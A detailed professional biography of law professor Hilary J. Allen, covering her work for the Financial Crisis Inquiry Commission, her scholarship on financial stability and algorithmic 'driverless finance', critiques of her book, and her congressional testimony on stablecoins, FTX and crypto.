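# Hilary J. Allen: a professional biography, from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to criticism of fintech and AI

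## Legal training, law practice and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2001–2011

Hilary J. Allen is a professor of law at American University Washington College of Law in Washington, D.C., where she teaches banking law, securities regulation and business associations. She specializes in financial stability regulation, meaning rules meant to prevent financial crises or make them less severe, and in new financial technologies that she thinks may cause another crisis. According to her faculty page, *Hilary Allen*, she has written more than twenty law review articles, the book *Driverless Finance* (2022) and the online serial *FinTech Dystopia*, and has testified before committees of both houses of Congress. She began her career at commercial law firms. In 2010, between two periods at one of them, she worked for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the ten-member body that Congress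 created in 2009 to determine the causes of the 2008 financial crisis.

### Sydney, London and New York

Allen earned a Bachelor of Arts from the University of Sydney in 2001, with a double major in government and English literature, and a Bachelor of Laws in 2003. She finished ninth of 236 in law, with first class honors. Her CV at American University Washington College of Law also lists a 2002 exchange scholarship to Duke Law School.

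Her first job was as a paralegal in the finance and capital markets group of Clifford Chance in London, from January to July 2003. That October she joined Blake Dawson Waldron, a Sydney firm now part of Ashurst, as a graduate in its financial services and technology groups. She became a lawyer in financial services there in November 2004. In May 2006 she moved to New York as an associate in the finance group of Shearman & Sterling. She was working there as a bank-finance lawyer when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and she left in June 2009.

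Barry Ritholtz, who hosts an interview program on Bloomberg Radio, asked Allen about these years in February 2026. In Ritholtz's *Transcript*, she divides her work into two parts. One was transactional work, typically for banks financing leveraged buyouts. In a leveraged buyout, an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company's own earnings usually have to repay. The bank's lawyers negotiate the terms of the loan, such as what the bank can seize if the borrower defaults.

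Leverage means investing with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. Suppose a buyer pays $100 million for a company, using $30 million of its own money and $70 million borrowed from a bank. Ignoring interest, if the company's value rises 20% to $120 million, the buyer's stake grows from $30 million to $50 million, a gain of two thirds. If the value falls 20% to $80 million, the buyer loses two thirds of its money and still owes the bank $70 million.

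The other part of Allen's work was regulatory advice: reading new financial laws, first in Australia and later in the United States, and working out what clients had to do to comply. She thinks she enjoyed this more, because there was more law in it. Practice in general had less law in it than she wanted, she told Ritholtz, and so she went to Georgetown University Law Center in Washington to take a master's degree, do some academic writing and then become a professor. She received her Master of Laws in securities and financial regulation in 2010, first in her class. (She speaks of seven years in practice before this step. The dates on her CV make it a little over six, and seven with the year she spent at Shearman afterwards.)

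### The commission

President Obama signed the law that created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) on May 20, 2009. Democratic leaders in Congress chose six of its members and Republican leaders four, all of them private citizens. Phil Angelides, a former treasurer of California, was chairman, and Bill Thomas, a former Republican congressman, was vice chairman. Congress gave them 22 topics to investigate, from credit ratings to pay, and told them also to examine every major financial institution that had failed or would have failed without government help. It did not ask for policy recommendations. In the *Preface* to the FCIC's final report, the members compared their job to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes to help prevent future ones.

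In *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the Politics of Governmental Investigations*, the legal scholar Perino (2012) puts the FCIC's initial budget at $8 million, compared with roughly $50 million for the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. He concedes that the comparison is loose but thinks that untangling decades of private decisions and public policy should, if anything, have cost more than the FCIC received.

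Most of the senior staff arrived in November and December 2009, and the commissioners wanted to hold a first hearing in January with the heads of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America. Christopher Seefer, who became director of investigations, described the staff's routine in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2019). They read a company's public filings and what analysts had written about it, did their own financial analysis, and talked to its executives and regulators. They then wrote a briefing book with suggested questions for the commissioners. After each hearing, they sent the witnesses written follow-up questions. Seefer estimated that about 90 percent of what the staff learned came from work outside the hearings.

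Allen joined in January 2010, the month of that first hearing. One of her Georgetown professors had gone to work on the commission's staff and brought her in, and she worked there two days a week while finishing her degree. Her CV gives no job title, only the commission's name and the dates, January to May 2010. Ritholtz (2026), in *MiB*, calls her "a staffer", and a critical reviewer of her first book, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes her similarly. She left about eight months before the report appeared and before most of the open fighting over its text.

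Some of the trouble had started while Allen was there. The commissioners could issue a subpoena only if the chairman and vice chairman agreed, or if a majority that included at least one Republican appointee voted for it. Angelides said that he preferred voluntary cooperation. Perino considers this a mistake, because banks receive subpoenas all the time and do not take them as an insult. His best example is Goldman Sachs, which stalled from January, then sent five terabytes of documents without an index, and became helpful, for a while, only after a subpoena in June. Seefer, who was at the commission when Perino was not, did not think that the lack of subpoenas had hindered the work much, because the threat of one, and even more the threat of bad publicity, was usually enough. But he also thought that Goldman had been trying to delay until the commission ran out of time.

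### What the commissioners concluded

The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of hearings, according to GovInfo's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). The 662-page report came out on January 27, 2011. Its first conclusion was that the crisis was avoidable.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's account of the crisis begins with a housing bubble fed by low interest rates, easy credit and scant regulation. Lenders made trillions of dollars of risky mortgages, and financial firms packaged these into securities and sold them around the world. When the bubble burst, the holders of the securities lost hundreds of billions of dollars.

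Leverage made those losses dangerous. A bank that holds $40 of assets for every $1 of its own money loses that dollar if its assets fall by 2.5 percent. The commission found that the five major investment banks, including Lehman, had so little capital that a small drop in asset values could wipe them out. They also borrowed much of their money overnight, so they needed lenders to renew the loans every day. A nervous lender could decline to lend again the next morning, without suing anyone or waiting for a default.

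The trouble spread in September 2008, when Lehman failed and the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly did. The big firms had tangled dealings with one another and outsiders could not see what was on their balance sheets, so lenders pulled back from good and bad borrowers alike, and credit markets seized up. Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one firm or market will spread like this until the financial system stops working. The American Library Association's notice of the published volume, *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, puts the damage at 26 million people unemployed or underemployed, four million foreclosures and $11 trillion of lost personal wealth.

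Rules that protect individual customers address only part of the problem. Such a rule might require a seller to tell the truth about the mortgages inside a security. But even if every buyer had had accurate information, enough firms buying the same security with overnight loans could still have made the financial system fragile. Financial stability regulation addresses this fragility, for instance by making banks fund themselves with more of their own money.

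According to the commission, existing rules had failed partly because firms had found ways around them. Congress had included regulatory arbitrage, which means designing a product to escape rules that apply to similar products, among the commission's 22 topics. The derivatives boom is an example. In his conversation with Allen, Ritholtz described how a law passed before the crisis let firms sell what was in effect insurance without holding the reserves that an insurer needs. The commission also pointed to a "shadow banking" system that rivaled ordinary banks in size and relied on short-term debt much as they do, but lacked the protections against panics that the United States had built for them. It also criticized the government for letting firms choose their regulators, in "a race to the weakest supervisor".

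The other part of the answer was that regulators had not used powers they already had. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent mortgage standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have required the investment banks to hold more capital, but neither did. This matters for Allen and others who want stronger rules, because a new rule does not make an unwilling regulator apply it.

Only the six Democratic appointees endorsed these conclusions, as KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011) noted. The four Republican appointees dissented but disagreed among themselves. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas called the majority's approach "too broad". They argued that not everything that had gone wrong before 2008 had caused the crisis, and that an explanation should identify the important causes and show how they interacted.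 Holtz-Eakin also harshly criticized the process. In remarks that the R Street Institute (2018) published, he recalled Angelides spending a full day urging ten people in a room to reach consensus while refusing to change his own interpretation.

Peter Wallison, of the American Enterprise Institute, dissented alone and blamed federal housing policy. He argued that the government had pushed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, to finance more loans to people with low and moderate incomes. In his view, the companies lowered their standards to meet their targets, and private lenders lowered theirs too because the two companies dominated the market.

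The majority also faulted Fannie and Freddie, calling them the "kings of leverage", but differed from Wallison on motive and timing. It found that Fannie Mae had taken on many risky loans in pursuit of market share, profits and bonuses, just as the housing market was peaking. If that is right, Fannie was to a considerable extent following private lenders, and Wallison has cause and effect reversed. According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *An Examination of Attacks Against the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), every other commissioner rejected his theory. That document is partisan, and Perino warns against taking it on trust, but this claim has independent support because the three other Republicans wrote their own dissent instead of signing his.

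### What Allen took from it

Allen told Ritholtz that the commission taught her that many things combine to cause a crisis, so understanding one requires looking across the whole system. She complained of a "silo mentality", in which people loosen the rules for their own small part of finance without considering the effects elsewhere. She also said that the attempt to tell the crisis as a story, in which complicated things knit together, has stayed with her.

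This is close to how the majority worked, and it invites the objection that the three dissenters made. Looking everywhere is a sensible way to begin an inquiry, but it does not establish which findings mattered, and someone who has learned to see connections between everything may end up with a very long list of causes. Allen's lesson is probably best read as advice on where to look, which the dissenters had less reason to dispute.

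The second lesson is what she calls "a healthy skepticism of innovation rhetoric". She recalls people arguing before 2008 that complex new derivatives needed no regulation because they were innovative, the parties were sophisticated, and rules would hold back progress. The commission likewise reported that financial firms had argued that steady regulation would stifle innovation. How strongly the episode supports her skepticism depends on what caused the crisis, which the commissioners disputed. The majority held that lightly regulated new products helped turn a housing slump into a global crisis, while Wallison mainly blamed government policy, which would mean that the innovators' plea for light rules did much less harm.

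All of this is Allen's own account, given sixteen years later in an interview about a book that attacks Silicon Valley's role in finance. She says in the interview that she "didn't think a ton about technology at that time", and that when she first looked at fintech (financial products built on newer technology, such as payment apps, online lending, crypto and AI trading tools) she generally accepted the claim that it was revolutionary and made things more efficient. So it took her some years to apply to software the skepticism she had learned from derivatives. Allen's *The FCIC and Shadow Banking* (2015), a talk she gave at a seminar on the crisis in California, is earlier evidence that she was still thinking about the commission.

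In June 2010 Allen returned to the finance group at Shearman & Sterling. The following month the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation after the crisis, became law. The commission did not publish its report for another six months, and Perino finds no sign that its work influenced the act. Allen told Ritholtz that Dodd-Frank did not go further, for example by separating ordinary banking from Wall Street trading again, because the Obama administration had one chance at a very large reform and used it on healthcare. By the time it turned to finance, she said, the industry was in a better position to argue for weaker rules.

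The act did create the kind of work she liked. In November 2010 she moved to Shearman's financial institutions advisory and financial regulatory group, when banks had to work out how to comply with the new rules. She left in May 2011 and began teaching law at Loyola University New Orleans that August.

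## Teaching posts, early scholarship and Driverless Finance, 2011–2022

Allen was an assistant professor at Loyola University New Orleans until December 2013. She held a visiting post at Brooklyn Law School in 2014, and that July she became an associate professor at Suffolk University Law School in Boston, which gave her tenure in 2017. She also held visiting posts at UC Davis School of Law in 2017 and at her alma mater, the University of Sydney, in 2018. In August 2018 she moved to Washington as a tenured associate professor at American University Washington College of Law. She became a full professor there in August 2021 and was associate dean for scholarship from 2022 to 2024.

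In her 2026 interview with Ritholtz, she called this a "very non-traditional path to academia". She had practiced law for longer than most new professors, and her CV lists neither a judicial clerkship nor a doctorate, credentials that American law schools often look for. She credits Patricia McCoy, a law professor who had written about Wall Street's financing of predatory mortgages, with supporting her anyway. Allen said McCoy saw her passion for preventing financial crises and overlooked her lack of polish.

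### What financial stability means and who should protect it

Allen's first articles were on particular financial products, starting with money market funds in 2010 and then contingent convertible bonds, or "cocos", in 2012. Banks issue cocos as debt that turns into shares if the bank gets into trouble. She then turned to the broader questions of what regulators mean by "financial stability" and which of them should be responsible for it.

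After 2008, regulators around the world adopted financial stability as their goal without agreeing on what it meant, and countries that define it differently will struggle to apply the same international rules. Allen proposed a definition in 2014 and restated it in *Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020), a law review article that shares its title with her later book. The article defines a financial system as stable when its institutions and markets function well and can withstand shocks, so that they can keep moving money from savers to borrowers, managing risk and making payments. Economic growth depends on these services. Under this definition, a bank can fail or share prices can fall without any loss of stability, provided that the services continue.

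In *Putting the “Financial Stability” in Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2015), Allen argued that regulators should put stability ahead of the efficiency of the financial sector, because finance is a means to wider economic growth. American share prices regained their pre-crisis level in March 2012, when unemployment was still 8.2%, compared with 4.6% in June 2007. Most people depend on wages far more than on shares, so she considers the long slowdown the worst of the damage. The comparison makes her case look slightly stronger than it is, because mid-2007 was near the top of a boom. It also doesn't show how much efficiency regulators should give up for a given amount of safety. But it suggests that share prices are a poor guide to whether a crisis is over.

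The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for such threats. The council brings together the heads of the existing federal financial regulators, which Allen considered its main weakness. It had little staff of its own. Its members' agencies, except perhaps the Federal Reserve, had no clear duty to prevent crises, so they could easily neglect the task when the economy was booming. The law also left "financial stability" undefined, which made it easier for companies to challenge the council's decisions in court. Allen also worried about the two strongest members, because the Treasury Secretary is close to the president's politics and the Federal Reserve tends to favor solutions designed for banks.

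Her preferred reform was to abolish the council and make a single, well-funded agency responsible for the soundness of all financial institutions, modeled on the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority. She doubted that the United States would do this, so she also proposed smaller changes, such as giving every financial regulator a legal duty to promote stability. A single agency would end the confusion over responsibility, but it would do less to fix the problem the FCIC had found at the Federal Reserve, which had the necessary power and did not use it. Allen also wanted to protect financial regulators from political swings, which would make it harder for voters to correct regulators' mistakes.

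### The turn to technology

Allen turned to technology gradually. She published an article on Bitcoin in 2017 and one on the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2018 that discussed high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. In "Regulatory Sandboxes" (2019), she examined schemes that let firms apply to test new products on a limited number of customers while the regulator loosens or waives certain rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one in 2016.

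Allen saw some use in this kind of contact. A regulator who talks to a firm early learns about the technology, and the two may cooperate instead of fighting. Broad principles also let regulators deal with products that nobody foresaw when writing the detailed rules. But she warned that leaving more to industry, without firm limits and penalties, "can sometimes have deregulatory consequences". She was also wary of the promise that fintech would bring financial services to people whom banks neglect, since this might sometimes just be a way to make money from a growing group of "uninformed consumers". Allen repeated both warnings in 2020.

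Allen next turned to a problem that a small trial in calm markets cannot reveal. Such a trial can show whether customers understand a product, but not what happens when half the market uses it during a panic. In May 2019, on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, she described her term "driverless finance", meaning financial decisions that software increasingly makes by itself. Critics of such software had mostly worried about privacy and discrimination, which harm a firm's own customers, while Allen was asking about harm to everyone else. The makers of driverless cars have to consider other drivers as well as passengers, and she thought bystanders to a financial crash deserved the same care.

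### HAL Bank

Allen's book *Driverless Finance* came out in 2022. She hoped it would scare enough people to create momentum for change, according to the ABA Journal (2022), which interviewed her for a podcast that February.

*Driverless Finance* opens with an extract from an imaginary 2031 report, modeled on the FCIC's. HAL Bank, which has become too big to fail, owns BotWay, a company that builds a trading program using data from the crypto markets. The program goes wrong, the trouble spreads, and the government bails out HAL. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, the imaginary investigators name the growth of the crypto market as a key cause and call the government and the Federal Reserve "ill-prepared". Allen's 2020 article explains the mechanisms that could produce such a failure.

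BotWay's program would probably use machine learning, in which programmers choose the data and the software finds patterns in it. The software finds correlations but cannot identify which ones reflect causes, and often nobody can explain why it made a particular decision. It would also have little data on disasters. Carmakers can pool data from a whole fleet, so events that are rare for any one car gradually add up to a useful record. But financial crises may come decades apart and then happen all at once, so a trading program has no time to learn from them and is likely to underestimate the danger.

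HAL's managers could overrule the program, but Allen expects they often would not. People tend to trust a computer's answer, especially when it makes them money, and a strategy that ignores rare disasters looks very profitable until one happens. This is one way complexity makes finance fragile, because it lets risk build up unnoticed.

Other firms might be making the same mistake. If BotWay's rivals buy software from the same few suppliers, or train it on the same market history, their programs will tend to buy the same assets and later sell them together. Robo-advisers, which invest people's savings automatically, show how this could happen. Most sort their customers into five to eight types and build a portfolio for each, so one change to a program can move many people's money. Programs can also amplify one another's errors. Two Amazon sellers once used software that set each seller's price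 in response to the other's, and the price of a book called *The Making of a Fly* rose from a few dollars to more than $23 million.

Borrowing and speed can then turn a fall in prices into a crisis. For example, if HAL has $100 billion of assets, funded with $5 billion of its own money and $95 billion of debt, a 2% loss leaves it with $3 billion of its own money behind $98 billion of assets. (These round numbers are not Allen's.) To get its own share back to 5%, it has to sell $38 billion of assets and use the proceeds to repay lenders. Sales on that scale push down prices in other markets, and other firms then have to sell too. Programs could do much of this before anyone knows whether the first fall was real or a mistake.

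Self-executing contracts would make it harder to stop. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement when it receives certain data. Allen's example is a "smart coco", a software version of the bonds she wrote about in 2012. It might turn into shares when the bank's capital ratio (its own money as a share of its assets, weighted by risk) fell below 5.125%. The contract could take this ratio directly from the bank's computer model. If a bug made the model give a false figure of 5%, the bonds would convert at once. Investors would probably take this as a sign of trouble and stop lending to the bank, which could then run short of cash. With a paper contract, a person would have to carry out the conversion and could check the number first.

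Reversing the conversion might also be difficult. The contract would run on a shared ledger, and if no central authority controlled the ledger, a majority of those who validate its transactions would have to agree to the change. A court might not know who these validators were. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor has argued that suspending or relaxing contracts has repeatedly saved the financial system from collapse, and Allen fears that smart contracts would prevent this. Official promises of support are meant to calm people and might have no effect on a trading program. In a talk reported in American University Washington College of Law's *Professor Allen Discusses Her New Book, "Driverless Finance"*, she said that governments might be unable to respond to a fintech crisis as overwhelmingly as they had in 2008.

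Parts of this have already happened. High-frequency trading played a role in the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices briefly plunged, and the market for US government debt had a similar episode in October 2014. Neither did lasting damage to the financial system. In 2017 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, found no compelling risks to stability from new fintech products. Machine learning might reduce some correlation by giving investors more personal advice. Allen reports all of this in her article, which she says is "not intended to be an even-handed discussion", because others had already praised fintech's benefits at length. She presents HAL's failure as a possibility and does not say how likely it is.

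### Precautionary regulation

Allen's remedy is precautionary regulation, which she had argued for since 2013. It means acting against a possible serious harm before anyone can measure its probability. Her version requires a firm to explain a product to the regulator before selling it, but not to prove that the product is safe, which she thinks is impossible in finance.

In the book, she adopts a three-test licensing scheme from Saule Omarova, a Cornell law professor whose nomination to a senior bank-regulation post under President Biden was withdrawn. The economic purpose test requires a firm to show that its product meets a real need. The institutional capacity test concerns the firm's ability to manage the product's risks, and the systemic effects test concerns the product's possible effects on the rest of the financial system. BotWay would have to explain what its program was for, show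 that HAL's managers could control it, and consider what would happen if every large bank ran something similar.

Allen suggests running the program in a test mode instead of having regulators read its source code. Even experts cannot reliably predict from code how a program will behave, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission once sought high-frequency traders' code but gave up under pressure from the industry. Regulators could also require a circuit breaker, so that an outsider could pause a smart contract in an emergency, and could make trading programs take part in "war games" about imaginary crises. She warns that programs that all train on the same imaginary crisis may learn to react in the same way, so regulators would have to keep changing the scenarios.

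Licensing might bring some of its benefit before a regulator decided anything, because a firm that could not explain its product might simplify or abandon it. Licensing would not easily reach anonymous programmers who work for no regulated firm, so Allen proposes reaching them indirectly, by making it expensive for banks to hold smart assets that do not meet set standards.

All this requires regulators who understand software. Allen would put many of them in the Office of Financial Research, which the Dodd-Frank Act created within the Treasury to help fill gaps in the government's financial data. In November 2020 she had called for "resurrecting" the office, and in the book she wants it to become a hub of scientific and technical expertise for other regulators.

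### The Cato review

In *Could Fintech Crash the Economy?* (2022), a review for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, McKinley objects above all that Allen relies on what "can" or "might" happen and never estimates how likely her disasters are. One of his examples is her discussion of the payment app Venmo. Federal deposit insurance did not protect balances in the app, so Allen thought that bad news could start a run on it, and that such a run could endanger the whole financial system as people kept more money there. McKinley replies that she gives no probability for this and does not show that Venmo does anything critical. He wants the company and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to state clearly that the balances are uninsured, and then let customers take the risk if they want to.

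Allen's book explains why she does without a probability, in passages that Life Itself's *Driverless Finance Notes* quote at length. Her main reason comes from the economist Frank Knight. A gambler rolling a die knows the odds, but regulators facing a new financial technology may not even know what kinds of things could go wrong, so a probability would be little better than a guess. The benefits of preventing a crisis are just as hard to estimate, since economists disagree enormously even about what the 2008 crisis cost. She also argues that while regulators wait for evidence, innovators collect the profits, and the public bears most of the loss if the risk turns into a disaster. By then the industry may also be strong enough to resist new rules.

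This is a good answer to the objection that regulators should do nothing until they have a probability, but it does not tell them where to stop. Anyone can imagine a disaster for almost any product, and the value of a blocked product is uncertain too. Allen concedes that a ban could do society more harm than good. She gives stability priority because it benefits the largest group of people, but that reason applies only if the product really threatens stability, and she and McKinley disagree about when that is the case. Without a probability, regulators might partly rely on rougher signs of risk, such as a product's size, the amount of borrowing behind it and its links to big banks. By those signs, HAL Bank would deserve close attention and the Venmo of 2022 rather little. Allen takes a step towards this approach by suggesting that some requirements scale with the size of the firm.

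McKinley also calls her history of 2008 one-sided, saying that she blames mortgage lenders and mortgage-backed securities but leaves out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The criticism is fair, since even the FCIC's majority faulted both companies. He also objects to her praise for the "Herculean" efforts of the Federal Reserve and other agencies. She was praising only the rescue, but her own remedy depends on supervision before a crisis, which those agencies had done badly.

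His criticism of the Office of Financial Research is harder to answer. He writes in the Cato Institute's review that the office gets $75 million a year and has little to show for a decade of work. Even the financial stress index that Allen mentions closely resembles one that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. Her call to resurrect the office suggests that she was not satisfied with it either. Better staff and stronger political support might fix it, but until they did, her licensing system would depend on an unproven office.

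### The collapse of Synapse

Two years after the book appeared, a company called Synapse failed in a way that partly resembled her Venmo example. Financial apps that were not banks used Synapse to place customers' money with partner banks, often in pooled accounts, and relied on its records of who owned what. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May the accounts froze, and more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. Jelena McWilliams, the court-appointed trustee and a former head of the FDIC, reported that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed.

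Many of those customers had believed that federal insurance protected them, because the apps advertised their links to insured banks. But deposit insurance pays out when a bank fails, and here the company between the apps and the banks had failed. The clear warning McKinley proposed might have helped some of them, but only if it had explained this distinction and not just stated whether a bank in the chain was insured.

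Synapse's failure did not cause any bank failures or a wave of forced selling, and lending and payments continued elsewhere. By Allen's own definition, the financial system remained stable. The sum was also tiny compared with the trillions of dollars in American bank deposits, so the case offers little evidence about what she had warned of, the failure of a much larger intermediary.

Synapse's customers also did not start a run, as Venmo's do in Allen's example. The main problem was with records, and the freeze left customers no chance to withdraw their money. This is closer to what Allen wrote about operational failures in March 2020, when she noted that governments had designed capital rules, deposit insurance and emergency lending with panics and runs in mind. The FDIC's response to Synapse was fairly modest. In September 2024 it proposed that banks with such pooled accounts keep accurate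 records of what each customer owns and check them daily. Regulators can justify a rule like that as customer protection, without showing that an app could cause a financial crisis.

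## Testimony to Congress and the case against crypto, 2021–2025

Allen's first testimony to Congress, in June 2021, was about climate change and came before *Driverless Finance* was published. According to American University Washington College of Law's *Professor Hilary Allen Testifies Before House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection* (2021), she urged regulators to strengthen the financial system in advance, because a crisis is hard to contain with emergency measures once it has started. Her next four appearances were about crypto and the technology behind it. Her CV at the law school lists all five.

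| Date | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2021 | House Financial Services, Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Financial Institutions | Climate change as a systemic risk |
| December 14, 2021 | Senate Banking | Stablecoins |
| December 14, 2022 | Senate Banking | The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX |
| April 27, 2023 | House Financial Services, Subcommittee on Digital Assets, Financial Technology and Inclusion | Gaps in the regulation of crypto markets |
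| June 5, 2024 | The same House subcommittee | Tokenization of ordinary assets |

She also advised regulators. In 2022 and 2023 she served on a crypto task force of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system. In 2023 she joined the Technology Advisory Committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets.

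In May 2022, Allen spoke at a CFTC roundtable on FTX's plan to let software manage ordinary customers' leveraged trades around the clock. If prices fell at night, a customer could receive a demand for more collateral while asleep and find by morning that the software had sold everything. Allen and two colleagues wrote to the CFTC to oppose the plan. FTX collapsed in November 2022 for other reasons.

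### Why she prefers an ordinary database

A blockchain is a database that many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of. On a public, permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin's or Ethereum's, anyone with the right software can run a node without showing identification. A dishonest operator might approve a false transaction, such as one that spends the same coin twice, so the designers made approval expensive. Bitcoin operators compete at costly computations for the right to add the next batch of transactions. Ethereum operators put up their own coins, which they can lose if they cheat.

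In *Next Generation Infrastructure*, her testimony on tokenization, Allen (2024) argues that nobody can eliminate the expense of approving transactions on a public blockchain, because cheap approval would make cheating cheap too. This expense causes delays and high fees at busy times. A bank's database avoids the problem because the bank decides who may change the records, and a court can hold the bank responsible.

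She also asks who repairs the software. Banks employ large teams for this, while a handful of people funded by grants maintain Bitcoin's code, and no regulator supervises them. Early in Bitcoin's history, someone used a bug to create 184 billion bitcoin. The developers fixed the bug and moved everyone to a corrected ledger, though no law required them to.

Allen thinks blockchains also fail to remove the need to trust any one institution, which is the reason for accepting their drawbacks. In *The Superficial Allure of Crypto*, a 2022 article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, she wrote that Bitcoin soon came to depend on a small group of developers and "mining pools", which combine many computers' power. In *The Future of Digital Assets*, Allen (2023) cites an estimate by the security firm Trail of Bits that four entities could disrupt Bitcoin. Two could have disrupted Ethereum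 before it changed its approval system in 2022. She expects control to concentrate however the software is designed, because nodes earn money for approving transactions and large nodes have lower costs.

Her comparison depends on people being able to trust their banks and courts. Someone whose government freezes its opponents' accounts might gladly accept slow and costly payments. The comparison is much more convincing for the American financial system, which Congress had asked her about.

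### Shadow banking again

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is an attempt to provide loans, trading and insurance through smart contracts on a blockchain, without banks or brokers. In the law review article *DeFi*, Allen (2023) calls it "Shadow Banking 2.0". The first version of shadow banking, which the FCIC had described, consisted of derivatives, securitizations and money market funds.

Allen worries most about leverage. Houses and company shares are limited in number, which puts some limit on how much people can borrow against them. But anyone who can program can create a new crypto token for almost nothing, and no law restricts which tokens a DeFi lender accepts as collateral.

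Suppose a trader has $100 of tokens and a lender will advance 60% of their value. The trader borrows $60, buys more tokens, borrows $36 against those, and repeats this until the original $100 supports $250 of tokens and $150 of debt. A 40% fall in the price would wipe out the trader's stake. Smart contracts would start selling the collateral well before that, and the sales would push the price down for everyone else who had borrowed against the same token.

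Allen argues that society gets very little in return for this risk. In her view, DeFi offers familiar services whose only novelty is a supposed lack of intermediaries, and she finds that it is full of them. She concludes that regulators should feel free to clamp down.

In a column about her article, the crypto news site CoinDesk (2022) rejected the comparison with 2008. DeFi does differ in at least one way, because its transactions appear on a public ledger, whereas in 2008 lenders could not see who owed what to whom. But the public ledger did not prevent the collapse of Terra's stablecoin in May 2022. Terra had been the second-largest DeFi system in December 2021, with more than $20 billion in it.

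### How a stablecoin run spreads

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The issuer typically sells each token for a dollar, promises to buy it back at the same price, and keeps the money in reserves such as Treasury bills and bank deposits. Terra's coin had no such reserves and relied on trading in a sister token, Luna. At the December 2021 hearing, Toomey (2021), the committee's senior Republican, said in his opening statement, *Stablecoins*, that these tokens could make payments faster and cheaper, especially across borders. Allen saw them mostly as a way into crypto speculation.

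A month before the hearing, a group of federal regulators had recommended that only insured banks be allowed to issue stablecoins. Allen disagreed. Her 2022 testimony, *Crypto Crash*, described bank regulation as a bargain in which banks accept limits on their risks and get deposit insurance and emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. This safety net tempts banks to gamble, but the public accepts that because banks lend to businesses and households. She did not see what growth stablecoins would bring in return for the same help. Government backing would also make stablecoins more popular, which would help DeFi grow because it depends on them.

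Allen told Senator Elizabeth Warren at the hearing that stablecoins were vulnerable to runs, according to Warren's office (2021). Fifteen months later, there was a run on the stablecoin USDC. On Friday, March 10, 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, which had lost heavily on bonds as interest rates rose. That night Circle, which issues USDC, said that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was at the bank. Federal insurance covered only $250,000 of that deposit.

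If Circle had lost the whole deposit, it would have had $36.7 billion to back $40 billion of coins, or about 92 cents each. But if Circle had kept paying a full dollar to everyone who redeemed, the loss would have fallen on the holders who stayed. The first $20 billion of redemptions would have left $16.7 billion for the other $20 billion of coins, or less than 84 cents each. After $30 billion of redemptions, the remaining holders would have had 67 cents per coin. So it made sense to leave early, even for someone who thought the others were overreacting.

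On Saturday USDC traded as low as about 87 cents, less than it would have been worth if the entire deposit had been lost. DAI, another stablecoin backed in large part by USDC, fell too. On Sunday the government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, and by Monday USDC was close to a dollar again.

A longer run could have harmed people who owned no crypto. To pay holders, an issuer has to sell Treasury bills and withdraw its deposits from banks. Large sales lower the price of assets that other firms hold, and large withdrawals can leave a bank short of cash. For this reason, Allen had asked Congress in December 2022 to stop banks from accepting stablecoin reserves as deposits. In March the trouble spread from a bank to a stablecoin instead, but the ban she proposed would have prevented that too.

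The episode also partly supports her on bailouts, because the bank depositors the government rescued included a stablecoin issuer. But the bank made the original mistake, and an issuer holding only short-term Treasury bills would not have had that gap in its reserves.

### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, a crypto exchange, and Alameda Research, a hedge fund. FTX lent its customers' assets to Alameda and accepted as collateral FTT, a token FTX had created. Alameda used the assets for risky trades and lost a great deal. In early November 2022, CoinDesk revealed how much of Alameda's balance sheet was FTT, and the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said Binance would sell its FTT. The token's price collapsed, customers rushed to withdraw assets that were no longer there, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

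At the Senate hearing a month later, Allen argued that this was not an ordinary fraud that happened to involve crypto. She borrowed an example from the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which a company creates 10 billion tokens and sells one million of them for $1 each. By the usual method, the 9.999 billion it has kept are worth $9.999 billion, although nobody has offered to buy them. When a firm can make its own collateral like this, she said, accounting and valuation no longer do much to check fraud.

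Jennifer Schulp, director of financial regulation studies at the Cato Institute, testified against her. Schulp said in *Crypto Crash* that FTX's failings did not appear to be intrinsic to crypto. The exchange had held customers' property and kept private books, like any traditional broker, and had done both badly. Crypto was meant to make such middlemen unnecessary. On a truly decentralized exchange, customers keep their own tokens, and anyone can inspect the code and transactions.

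Both of them are partly right. Lending out customers' property without telling them is an old kind of fraud that doesn't require a blockchain. But holding tokens it had created itself probably made it much easier for FTX to look solvent.

### From regulating crypto to banning it

Allen told the Senate that banning crypto would be the most straightforward way to protect investors and the financial system. She took the idea to a wider audience in April 2023, when *Foreign Affairs* published her article *The Case for Banning Crypto* (Allen, 2023). The podcaster Whittemore thought she was saying openly what some in the Biden administration already believed.

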